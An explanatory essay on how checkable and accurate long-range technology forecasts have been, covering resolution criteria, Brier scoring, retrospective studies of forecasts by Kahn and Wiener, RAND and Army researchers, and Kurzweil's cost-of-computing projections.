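# Which Measurable Aspects of a Technology's Long-Range Future Can Be Predicted

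## What it takes to check a forecast about a technology

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines and techniques will be able to do, when, at what price and with what consequences. In the United States it became an established field after the Second World War, first in military planning and later in civilian agencies and companies. Forecasters often look decades ahead. In the 1960s panels of experts described the year 2000, and people now make similar forecasts about artificial intelligence. Which aspect of a technology's future, if any, can anyone predict that far ahead, and how could we tell?

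Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation (now Coefficient Giving), wanted to know how far it could rely on long-range forecasts, so one of its researchers reviewed past ones. The resulting report, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), found little evidence about how accurate they were. It lists several reasons, the first being that some old forecasts were too vague to mark right or wrong. We use two terms from that work throughout. The forecast horizon is the number of years between making a forecast and the date it is about, and a long-range forecast is one with a horizon of ten years or more.

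### Five things a forecast can be about

A measurable dimension of a technology's future is an aspect that someone could observe and compare with a prediction. Five such dimensions cover most of what forecasters try to predict. The mobile phone, as a forecaster might have imagined it in 1950, shows how they differ.

| Dimension | A forecast from 1950 | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | A device that fits in one hand can carry a telephone call without a wire | One working device, at any date |
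| Arrival | Someone will make such a call by 1975 | A dated demonstration |
| Cost or performance | In 2000 a handset will cost under $200 and last two days on a charge | Price records and product tests |
| Use | In 2000 half of American adults will own one | Surveys and subscription counts |
| Effects on the economy and society | By 2000 these phones will have raised farm incomes in poor countries | An estimate of what incomes would have been without them |

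A forecaster can predict one aspect of a technology well and another badly. An engineer at Motorola made the first public call from a handheld cellular phone in 1973, so the arrival forecast was right. But most of the world's adults had no mobile phone until well into the 2000s, so anyone who took the 1973 call as a sign that mass use was close was wrong by about thirty years.

The possibility forecast has no date, so the lack of a working device in 2000 does not prove it wrong. Somebody might build one in 2010, and a single working device is enough to prove the forecast right. Effects are easy to date but hard to measure, because the measurement requires comparing the world with phones to a world without them, and records exist only for the first.

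Changing one word can turn a forecast about whether a technology will exist into a forecast about how widely it will be used. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), funded by Open Philanthropy, gives flying cars as an example. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true, because inventors had built some, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not.

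### Two forecasts, one of them checkable

A forecast is verifiable if its wording would let informed people with the available records agree, once its date has passed, on whether it was right. Muehlhauser counts a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 as verifiable, but not a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988.

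The forecast about weather forecasting probably comes from the panel of experts whom Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, questioned for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It has a window of dates but no quantity. It doesn't specify whether "reliable" refers to rain, temperature or storms, how many days ahead and for which places, or how often a reliable forecast may be wrong. "In use" is also unclear, since many people already used weather forecasts in 1964.

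These gaps can affect how the 1964 forecast is graded. In January 1978, well inside the forecast's window, the US General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, reported on the National Weather Service (GAO 1978). It found that short-range forecasts of temperature and precipitation were acceptably accurate, at least as a national average, but that long-range ones fell far short of being useful to planners. Two fair-minded graders could read that report and disagree about whether the 1964 forecast was correct, and I don't think anyone could show that either had made a mistake.

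The forecast could be repaired like this: "In 1988, the National Weather Service's forecasts of the next day's high temperature will miss by an average of no more than three degrees Fahrenheit across the fifty largest American cities, according to the Service's own records." Forecasters call these additions resolution criteria, which are the written rules, sources and date for judging the forecast.

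Where no good number exists, the criteria can name a judge. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, an earlier posting of Muehlhauser's article, describes a question on the forecasting website Metaculus that asked whether either of two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" by the end of 2018 that a new kind of nuclear reaction gave off excess heat. The question page named two people who would decide what counted as convincing, and three physicists who would vote if the two disagreed. This works, but it makes the forecast partly about the judges, and over thirty years there is a serious risk that they will be unwilling or unable to rule when the time comes.

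The 1977 forecast looks much better, and Muehlhauser lists it among those precise enough to judge, which seems slightly generous. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Average Fuel Efficiency of U.S. Passenger Cars and Light Trucks* (2012) gives an average of 28.5 miles per gallon for new passenger cars of model year 2000, but 21.9 for all the cars on the road that year. The forecast is therefore right about new cars and well off about cars in general. The sentence doesn't specify which was meant, though the surrounding text may. If "cars" includes light trucks, new light trucks averaged 21.3.

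A forecast also needs to name its data source, because agencies redefine what they count. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics warns that its figures for 2007 to 2010 use new categories and are not comparable with those for 1960 to 2006. Its passenger-car figure for 1980 to 1994 includes motorcycles. A forecaster in 1977 who had chosen 2010 instead of 2000 as the target year would have needed a rule for handling the change in categories.

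If a forecast doesn't include criteria for judging it, whoever grades it has to invent them. Mullins's team did so openly, with a lexicon in which "significant" meant more than 15%, "substantial" more than 30%, and "soon" one to five years. The team verified 435 of the 761 forecasts that looked specific enough to assess. It ran short of time as well as information, so the rest were not all impossible to verify. Only 22% of the 435, or about 96 forecasts, needed no interpretation.

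Rules that graders add afterwards can also give odd results. The 1964 RAND panel expected a world population of 4.3 billion in 1984, which was roughly a tenth too low, as the actual figure was close to 5 billion. Mullins's team still counted the forecast as a success because it treated forecasts as claims about when something would happen and allowed an error of 30% of the horizon either way. The world had passed 4.3 billion in 1979, five years early on a twenty-year forecast, which was within the margin. Open Philanthropy warns that this way of grading leads to counterintuitive judgments.

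The same switch can make a forecast look worse. The panel also expected 8 billion people by 2100. Bauman's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, RAND's own retrospective, puts that forecast about 80 years off because the population had already reached 7.8 billion by 2020. We can't know the error in the number of people until 2100.

### Scoring a probability

Muehlhauser gives the weather and fuel forecasts without any indication of how confident the forecaster was, which limits what a grader can learn from them. Someone who gets half of a set of predictions right was overconfident if they claimed 90% confidence in each, but well calibrated if they claimed 50%.

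Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts, so one failed 70% forecast doesn't show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated, and nobody can measure the calibration of a person who makes a single thirty-year prediction in a career.

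The Brier score, which bears the name of the meteorologist Glenn Brier, grades each forecast separately and then averages the results. Write *p* for the stated probability, and *o* for the outcome: 1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not. The score is (*p* − *o*)², and lower is better. For a forecast of 90%:

- the event happens: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- the event does not happen: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

Answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who says 90% every time and is right half the time averages (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41, which is much worse. If nine in ten of those forecasts came true, the average would be 0.09.

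Squaring the distance between forecast and outcome rewards forecasters for stating the probabilities they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If they state a probability *p*, their expected score is 0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*², which is lowest, and therefore best, at *p* = 0.7. Without squaring, their expected score would be 0.7(1 − *p*) + 0.3*p*, or 0.7 − 0.4*p*. That is lowest at *p* = 1, so they would do best by claiming to be certain. Statisticians call a rule that rewards honest probabilities a proper scoring rule. Muehlhauser found that some long-range studies whose organisers planned to check the results had not used one.

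It is easy to make forecasts that are well calibrated but uninformative. In Muehlhauser's example, a person repeatedly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads. The calibration is excellent, but the Brier score stays at 0.25.

### Checkable, correct and informative

Muehlhauser gives a similar example without probabilities, the forecast that world population will be larger than 5 billion in ten years. If made in 2019, when more than 7 billion people were alive, this forecast is checkable and, barring an enormous catastrophe, correct. It is also useless, because assuming no change already gives the right answer. To be informative, a forecast has to do better than a baseline, which is a simple method such as assuming no change or continuing the past trend.

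How much a forecast claims depends heavily on its date. In 1964 the RAND panel put the world population in 2000 at about 5.1 billion, 65% more than in 1963. "More than 5 billion in 2000" would have been a real claim then, because it was well above the "no change" figure. It would also have been right, since the population in 2000 was over 6 billion.

Correctness can also conflict with informativeness, because a forecaster can always make a forecast more likely to be correct by widening its range. *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, predicted that the world population in 2000 would be below seven billion, and also gave a figure of 6.4 billion. Mullins judged the first prediction correct and the second 4% off. A strict grader would pass only the first, though the second would have been far more useful to a planner in 1967.

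Anyone comparing a forecast with a baseline should choose the baseline before the outcome is known, because the choice can determine whether the forecast beats it. For example, the fuel forecast fails if it is read as covering all cars on the road, and the middle of its range, 28 miles per gallon, misses the 2000 figure of 21.9 by 6.1. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Average Fuel Efficiency of U.S. Passenger Cars, Light Trucks* puts the average at 13.9 in 1975, so a baseline of "no change" misses by 8.0, more than the forecast does. Extending the trend from 1970 (13.5) to 1975 gives 15.9 in 2000, a miss of 6.0, which is slightly better than the forecast. Extending the trend from 1960 (14.3) to 1975 instead gives about 13.2, a miss of about 8.7, and the forecast is again closer.

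If the forecast is read as referring to new cars, it was right, and the obvious baseline to compare it with is the law. In 1975 Congress required manufacturers' new cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon from 1985, and the standard was still 27.5 in 2000. Predicting 27 to 29 therefore meant assuming that the standwould last and that carmakers would meet it without going much beyond it. The forecast could have been wrong, but it was much less risky than it appears to a reader who knows only that the cars of 1975 averaged 13.9.

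## Predicted inventions graded decades later

Forecasts that name an invention and a year are the easiest long-range forecasts to collect. Futurists, military planners and government agencies published many of them after the Second World War. Most of the predicted years have now passed, and several teams have graded the forecasts, with very different results. One team found that 14% of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded, while another put the accuracy of military forecasts looking 20 to 30 years ahead at 76%. The teams used different grading rules, which explains part of the gap but probably not all of it.

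### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Herman Kahn made a name as a nuclear strategist at RAND before co-founding the Hudson Institute in 1961, and *The Year 2000* grew out of five years of that institute's work on the future. In it Kahn and Wiener list one hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, went through the list after the century had ended. Muehlhauser (2017) describes the method. Eight experts with backgrounds in industry and universities independently gave each forecast a score:

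- 1 ("Bingo"): a remarkable prediction that came true
- 2 ("Okay"): a good prediction that came true
- 3 ("Not yet"): it might still happen
- 4 ("Oops"): wrong
- 5 ("What?"): what were they thinking?

A forecast passed if its average score was 2 or lower. About 45% did.

The pass mark is stricter than it looks, because a forecast can fail even when most of the panel thinks it came true. If five experts say "okay" and three say "not yet", the average is 2.375 and the forecast fails. The scale also conflates two questions, whether an innovation arrived and how clever it was to foresee it.

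The panel gave its best scores to the predictions of cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and multiple applications for lasers. Two of the four worst predictions were of human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years. The other two were of cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence, and the use of nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and power.

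The grade for that last forecast is odd because, read literally, at least part of the forecast came true. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions for civilian purposes between 1965 and 1988, including one that made a lake in Kazakhstan. The experts may have been grading whether the practice caught on, or whether it was a good idea. Kay makes a similar point in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) about automated grocery and department stores, which were technically feasible by then but people did not want.

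*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions made by Americans in that period with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Technical expertise made little difference to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject made none. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

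How bad 45% is depends on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that a responsible opinion could argue for the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to happen, or only that they thought most of them had a good chance. Muehlhauser favours the first reading because the book next lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener call even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds from 1:5 to 5:1, or probabilities from 17% to 83%. If they considered every item on the main list more likely than anything on this second list, they gave each at least an 83% chance.

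The argument relies rather heavily on an imprecise phrase, since the two ranges could have overlapped, but the conclusion that the forecasters were overconfident doesn't depend on it. If they had assigned 90% to each forecast, with 45 right and 55 wrong, their average Brier score would be 0.45. It would be 0.39 at 83%, and 0.29 even at 65%. They would have earned a better score, 0.25, by answering 50% every time.

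### Why computing stood out

Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communication had come true, but no more than half had in any of the other eight: infrastructure and transportation, health, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. A forecaster who gave every item in computers and communication a 90% chance would have had a Brier score of about 0.17, so Kahn and Wiener's confidence was roughly justified in this field.

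Albright attributes the difference to trends. By 1967, the underlying hardware had been getting more capable and cheaper for long enough that a forecaster could see the trend. More capable components make more complicated products possible. Cheaper components make experiments less expensive, so more people join in, and their work keeps the trend going. Albright therefore advises forecasters to look for a sustained trend underneath an invention before predicting it. A natural next step is to extrapolate the trend itself, with error bars.

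This explanation is plausible, but Albright fitted it to one field out of nine after the results were known, and Kay's essay suggests another that gives the forecasters less credit. According to Kay, anyone who in 1966 had projected the past pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and lifestyles would have expected far more than happened, as the Hudson Institute did. In electronics, the same method would have led them to expect too little. If Kahn and Wiener also underestimated electronics, their computing innovations would have arrived well before 2000, and a panel that asked only whether they had arrived by then would have marked the forecasts correct. The 80% would then reflect a fast-moving field and a generous deadline as much as any foresight about timing. Deciding between the two explanations requires the dates when the innovations arrived.

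### Grading the year as well as the event

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, did grade the dates. Mullins co-wrote the article, which came out of work for the US Department of Defense. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports 310 verified forecasts in the first project, which Mullins connects with the article, and 1,055 in a 2012 extension.

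Fye's team used the 30% rule that Mullins later applied to the RAND panel's population forecast. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that, by this standard, 38 to 39% of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those with horizons of eleven years or more. The team also discarded forecasts with horizons of more than 20 years as outliers, so the 14% applies mostly to horizons of 11 to 20 years.

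Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of the forecasts, and only the time horizon and the method made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods did best overall, but expert opinion produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened. The team concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

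If that is right, an expert could know an invention was coming and still have no useful date for it. Mullins's 2018 study of 435 verified forecasts from 16 documents provides another way to check this. Of those forecasts, 128 are about technology, and the others cover population, the economy and natural resources. The last column of this table combines Mullins's counts of events that had happened with the twelve outliers that the team left out of its statistics.

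| Method | Verified forecasts | Happened near the predicted date | Happened at any date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% | 68% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% | 70% |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 59% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 52% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 36% |
| All, including 15 by other methods | 435 | 35% | 57% |

Expert opinion comes last in both columns. In this sample the experts were worse at predicting whether as well as when, the opposite of what Fye's team found. (Technology forecasts alone succeeded 37% of the time, close to the overall figure, and economic ones only 18%.)

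I would not read much into the experts' 16%, though, because nearly all 61 of their forecasts came from the RAND panel's 1964 report. About a quarter of these looked 36 years ahead, to 2000, and all of those failed. With only one panel, nobody can tell whether the score is low because experts in general forecast poorly, because these particular experts did, or because RAND's questions were hard.

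The 48% for quantitative trend analysis has a similar problem. Those forecasts came from three documents. In NASA's *Outlook for Space*, 19 of 28 forecasts were right (68%), while a United Nations report on urban and rural population and a Food and Agriculture Organization report on agriculture together had 19 right out of 50 (38%, the same as for models). Grading the NASA forecasts also took an unusual amount of judgment. Mullins's team classed 79% of them as needing moderate interpretation, and all of them needed at least some. Trend analysis may well be the better method, as one would expect from Albright's argument, but this comparison is weaker evidence for that than it first appears.

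Both teams reported that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Mullins's finding covers only events that happened, because an event that never happens has no date to compare with the forecast. When the forecasts were graded, 187 of the 435 had no recorded date of fulfilment. Some of these predicted that existing conditions would continue, and the team did not look for dates for them. But many of the rest failed because they were too optimistic, and leaving them out makes the errors look more evenly split between early and late than they were.

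### Were the forecasts better than guesses?

Mullins concludes that every method, including expert opinion, beat an uninformed guess, which the team estimated would succeed 21% of the time. The estimate assumes that the guesser picks a horizon at random between 1 and 36 years, and that the event is equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year span. For a 20-year forecast, the 30% rule allows six years on either side of the target year, so 13 of the 59 years would count as a success, a 22% chance. Averaging over all the horizons gives 21%.

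In this model, every event is certain to happen eventually. Real forecasters could predict inventions that would never exist, so someone who made up inventions at random would presumably score much lower than 21%.

The test also assumed what it should have had to show, that each method was at least as good as guessing. The team would drop this assumption only if a method did significantly worse. With outliers removed, expert opinion had a success rate of 17%, below the guesser's 21%, but the gap was small enough that it could have been bad luck. The team therefore kept its assumption and reported that experts beat guessing, when it had only failed to show that they did worse. The evidence for the trend methods and models is stronger, because their success rates were about twice the guesser's. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, finds its model of guessing unconvincing, along with the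 one that Fye's team used.

Mullins found that success hardly varied with the forecast horizon. It was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for more than 20. But the window in which a forecast counts as correct grows with the horizon, from seven calendar years for a ten-year forecast to about 21 for a 33-year one. In Mullins's model, which is crude, guessing succeeds 12% of the time for the first and 35% for the second. The ten-year forecasts therefore did nearly three times as well as guessing, whereas the longest ones, for which the guessing rate runs from 23% to 38%, did about as well as guessing or slightly better. Under this rule, the success rate would stay constant if errors grew in proportion to the horizon, so Mullins's result does not necessarily contradict that of Fye's team.

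### Military technology for 2020

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, searched for works from the 1990s that described warfare in 2020 and chose five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a defence analyst, the findings of an Army study group, and a thriller by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 forecasts, dropped statements that were too vague to judge, and reworded hedged forecasts as plain assertions, so that "It is possible that X will be available, if research on Z goes well" became "X will be available".

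Ten senior Army scientists then graded the forecasts, each skipping those outside their own expertise. They could give partial credit on a scale from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), though most grades were 0 or 1. When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti settled on a single grade, giving extra weight to whoever knew the field best.

A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically developed country had tested and demonstrated a complete system, put one on sale, or used one in operations, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti sensibly did not require that an army had bought the system in quantity. Armies often wait for a war before deploying a new system widely, so a count of deployed systems reflects politics as well as technology.

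The average grade was 0.76. Predictions about information technologies (sensors, command systems, cyber weapons and electronic warfare) averaged 0.87, and those about physical technologies, such as guns, missiles, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Sensing had the highest average, at 0.95, and weapons that fire at targets in direct view had the lowest, at 0.50.

That worst score partly results from pooling authors who disagreed. One source predicted that no ground vehicle or aircraft would carry laser weapons, while two others predicted an airborne laser that could shoot down other aircraft. The list has a similar pair about electromagnetic guns. At most one forecast in each pair could be right, so no more than seven of the nine forecasts in this category could be right. This has little effect on the overall comparison, because the physical group has 43 forecasts. The difference between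 the groups is also unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004 if a grade of 0.5 counts as a success, and p = 0.035 if it does not).

### A date to hit or a deadline to meet

Call the 30% rule the date rule, and Kott and Perconti's the deadline rule. Take a forecast from 1990 that some device will exist in 2010. The horizon is 20 years, 30% of that is six, and the date rule therefore requires the device to appear between 2004 and 2016. If it appears in 2001, the forecast fails under the date rule and passes under the deadline rule. Other arrival years give other combinations:

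| Device first works in | Date rule | Deadline rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Wrong | Right |
| 2001 | Wrong | Right |
| 2007 | Right | Right |
| 2013 | Right | Wrong |
| Never | Wrong | Wrong |

The date rule is sometimes more lenient than the deadline rule, since a device that is three years late passes only under the date rule. The deadline rule produces higher scores when early arrivals outnumber slightly late ones, which one would expect in a field that moves faster than forecasters think.

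Graders do encounter the case in the top row, where the predicted technology already existed when the forecast was made. The RAND panel predicted in 1964 that by 1984 the military would use a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon. The bazooka, which dates from 1942, fits that description. Mullins's team suspected that it was misreading the forecast, and its list of outliers records a 1964 forecast for 1984, apparently this one, as a failure with an error of 42 years. Under the deadline rule, the bazooka would have made the forecast a success. Kott and Perconti's list includes a 1996 forecast that there would be a stealthy cruise missile by 2020, but the US Air Force already had one in the early 1990s.

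The date rule can be just as perverse when a forecast comes true early. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that three deep-space stations would have in 1985. Muehlhauser points out that the team marked it wrong because the stations had already reached that state in 1972. A 1978 forecast predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, so most people would call the forecast decent. But it counted as a failure because the share had passed 55% in 1985, a little too early for a twelve-year forecast. Some forecasts have no arrival date, such as one that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000.

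The choice of rule explains at most roughly 22 of the 41 percentage points between Mullins's 35% success rate and Kott and Perconti's 76%. If events count as successes whenever they happened, Mullins's rate rises to 57%. A deadline rule could not give a higher rate, because it would exclude events that came late. Partial credit doesn't explain the rest of the gap. If only grades above 0.5 count as successes, 59 of the 81 military forecasts (73%) still pass.

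Albright's study gives another reason to think that another factor is involved. Its panel judged whether each predicted invention on the list had appeared by the end of the century, and found that only about 45% had.

Part of the remainder probably comes from how much each forecast required. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as fulfilled if a single experimental system existed anywhere in the developed world, whereas several of Kahn and Wiener's items required a technology to be "inexpensive" or "pervasive". The military forecasters may also have had more information. Kott and Perconti note that a major weapons programme now takes about two decades to get from concept to first operation. An analyst in 1996 who knew which programmes were under way could have named a fair number of the systems of 2020 without special insight. That would make the forecasts useful to a planner but limit what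 we can learn from them about technologies nobody has started working on.

Information technology's advantage holds up despite the differences in grading rules, because it appears within each study, where every forecast is graded by the same rule. Albright found it, and so did Kott and Perconti. Both studies used deadlines, so Kay's observation about electronics could explain both results. But Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robotics were more accurate than others, and they used the date rule, which counts a much too early arrival as a failure. That makes it harder to attribute the whole advantage to generous deadlines. I think the advantage is the best-supported finding in this literature, but its cause is less certain. Fye's team could not explain it from their data, and Kott and Perconti call the reasons "far from obvious".

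Competition between designs may be one reason physical technologies are harder to predict. Alexey Sukharev, a co-author of a 2026 study of Japanese expert surveys on transport, told HSE, a university in Moscow, that experts may go wrong because they cannot tell which of several similar technologies will succeed commercially. Sukharev gave the example of battery-electric cars prevailing over hydrogen fuel cells. An expert who correctly predicted that cars would run without petrol could still have been marked wrong for naming the wrong replacement.

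### Forecasts nobody could grade and inventions nobody predicted

All these percentages exclude forecasts that the graders set aside. Mullins's team gave no verdict on 326 of its 761 assessable forecasts. The overall success rate would have been 20% if all 326 had failed and 63% if all had succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but forecasts that are hard to check may well have a different success rate from those that are easy to check, and nobody knows whether it is higher or lower.

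Vague wording made even the forecasts that received a verdict harder to grade. Albright's experts agreed most about plainly worded items, such as satellite broadcasts to home receivers, and least about items like "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Kott and Perconti's graders had to guess what a novelist or a general had meant more than 20 years earlier, and may have guessed differently.

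Some of the things that forecasters had measured also disappeared or fell out of use. At least 17 of the forecasts in Mullins's collection were about gross national product, which agencies largely replaced with gross domestic product in the 1990s. At least eight were about places such as Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, which have since broken up, and few people in the 1970s would have thought to specify what to do in that case.

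Few of these forecasts came with a fair standard of comparison, but one small exercise that Kott and Perconti cite did. In 1981 researchers listed 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen within 30 years and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so this is modest evidence of skill. No such calculation is possible for Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations, because nobody in 1967 asked a comparable group of informed people what they expected. We therefore can't tell whether a forecast such as "pervasive business use of computers" was bold or commonplace.

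None of the studies counted the important inventions that the forecasters missed. Suppose a panel names ten inventions and eight of them appear, along with forty equally important ones it didn't name. The panel scores 80% but foresaw only a sixth of the important inventions that appeared. Similarly, an army that correctly predicts most of its own future equipment can still lose to a weapon that no forecaster listed. Kott and Perconti consider this omission perhaps the most serious limitation of their own work.

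## Kurzweil's claim that cost is predictable and projects are not

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, forecasts much as Albright recommended, by looking for a long-running trend underneath the inventions. In a July 2005 lecture, which he published as *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril* (2006), Kurzweil agreed that some things are hard to predict, such as Google's share price three years ahead or which wireless standard will win. But he said "I can give you a figure and it is likely to be correct" about the cost of a MIPS (a million computer instructions per second) in 2010, the cost of sequencing a base pair of DNA in 2012, and the resolution of brain scanning in 2014.

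He didn't follow this with the three figures, but he did give rates of improvement, and anyone can calculate a figure from a rate and a starting point. The three forecasts are for five, seven and nine years ahead, so none is quite long-range. The lecture also includes a long-range forecast that by 2020, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which Kurzweil estimated was enough to emulate a human brain. Later in 2005, in *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology*, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that he could use his models to forecast 20 years ahead.

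### Do research projects behave like a gas?

Kurzweil explained the difference with an analogy from thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but the gas as a whole follows known laws very precisely. He argued that a vast number of unpredictable projects likewise produce a predictable rate of improvement.

Suppose each of *N* projects typically misses its expected progress by σ. If the misses are independent, the average progress typically misses its expected value by only σ/√*N*. With 10,000 projects, that is a hundredth of one project's typical miss. For an average over the molecules in a litre of air, about 2.5 × 10²² of them, the same calculation gives less than a hundred-billionth of one molecule's typical deviation.

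Misses don't average out like this when projects share causes. If the misses of every pair of projects have a correlation of ρ, the typical miss of the average is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*), which never falls below σ√ρ. A correlation of only 0.1 leaves almost a third of the original uncertainty, even with a million projects.

Shared causes are easy to find in computing. Muehlhauser and Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014) describes how the cost of hard drive storage fell exponentially for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed fairly flat. Around 2004, faster clocks made processors too hot, and clock speeds stopped growing exponentially across the industry.

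Even if projects were independent, that wouldn't be enough to make cost predictable. Buyers move to the cheapest supplier, so a single very good project can change the price of a whole technology, which no single molecule can do to a gas. Averaging removes only the scatter around the expected rate of progress, and a forecaster still has to know that rate and whether it will last. Physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and number of molecules, but nobody has a comparable law for how fast chips get cheaper.

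The analogy therefore explains why a cost curve can look smooth, but gives little reason to expect it to continue. Kurzweil's evidence that the curves would continue was that they had already done so for decades, through wars and recessions. That record is real evidence, and his argument depends mostly on it.

### Moore's law and what to count

Moore's law is the best known of these trends, and people use the name for several different claims. Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip had roughly doubled every year since 1959. He was counting components on the chips with the lowest cost per component, and he predicted that such a chip would have 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years and switched to counting components on the most complex chips. Other people later changed the doubling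 time to 18 months and applied the law to processing power, then to computing power per dollar.

Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), argues that none of these versions was ever valid. That seems harsh on the first one. In 1975 Moore supported his forecast with a memory chip that had 16,384 bits, or about 32,000 components, half of what he had predicted. But he had predicted ten doublings in ten years, roughly a thousandfold increase, and the chip represented nine. On that reading it was only a year behind his forecast, which is very good for a ten-year prediction. Tuomi objects that Intel soon withdrew the chip, so it was probably not the cheapest per component. Compared with Intel's main processor of the time, which had 4,500 transistors, Moore's forecast was too high by a factor of 14.

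Later versions are just as sensitive to the choice. These figures come from Tuomi's article or follow from its data:

| What someone counts | Period | Time to double, or to halve for prices |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on Intel processors | 1971–2000 | About 24 months |
| MIPS of Intel processors | First two decades | Slightly over 36 months |
| Price of a desktop computer of fixed quality | 1976–1989 | About 50 months |
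| The same | Late 1990s | About 24 months |

The last two rows rely on economists' estimates of what the same features would have cost in different years, and those estimates vary a lot. Another study that Tuomi cites gives a halving time of 53 months for 1995 to 2000. The differences are large enough to ruin a plan. Over ten years, a price falls by a factor of 1,024 if it halves every 12 months, 32 if it halves every 24 months, and about five if it halves every 50 months.

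Kurzweil replied that if Tuomi were right, then the quarter-MIPS computer he had used at MIT in 1967, which cost several million dollars, and the 1,000-MIPS computer he had recently bought for $2,000 "never really existed". As Muehlhauser and Rieber point out, this misses Tuomi's argument. Tuomi was using "exponential" strictly, to mean growth at a constant rate, while Kurzweil was using it loosely. Tuomi had not denied that computers had improved enormously, or said that they improved in a straight line. Kurzweil's two computers show that the total improvement was enormous, but not that its rate was constant, because any two points lie on some exponential curve.

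The metrics have diverged further since then. Starting from the 42 million transistors of Intel's Pentium 4 in 2000, a doubling every two years gives about 172 billion in 2024. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced that year, has 208 billion, though on two pieces of silicon. Clock speed grew far less. Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, used an industry roadmap to project it to 2016, and according to Muehlhauser and Rieber, actual growth fell well short. The fastest desktop processors ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004 and at about 6 gigahertz twenty years later.

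A defender of Kurzweil can fairly say that buyers care about computation per dollar, not clock speed. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) also found that the broad trend was hard to break in imagined alternative histories, as long as a technological civilisation survived. But a forecaster has to pick the robust metric before one of the others fails, and in 2005 Kurzweil was publishing projections for both computation per dollar and clock speed.

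### The price of computing

Kurzweil said in 2005 that price-performance was doubling every year. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports Muehlhauser and Rieber's data as about 0.2 MIPS per dollar in 2000 and 630 in 2014. Assuming steady exponential growth between those points, a MIPS cost 28 cents in 2005 and 1.6 cents in 2010. At Kurzweil's rate, the price would have fallen from 28 cents to 0.9 cents by 2010, which is too low by a factor of 1.8.

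This is a good forecast, given that the price fell about eighteenfold in those five years, but a simple baseline was more accurate. In 2001 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that performance per dollar had grown by about 80% a year since 1980, and extending that rate gives 1.5 cents. The 2010 price is only an interpolation, so the exact ranking doesn't mean much, but there is no sign here that Kurzweil predicted better than someone who just continued the recent trend.

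The forecast for 2020 was more than 200 times too high. In September 2020 Nvidia released a $699 graphics card that could do about 30 trillion ordinary (single-precision) operations per second. At that price, $1,000 bought roughly 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, not the forecast 10¹⁶, even ignoring the cost of the rest of the computer.

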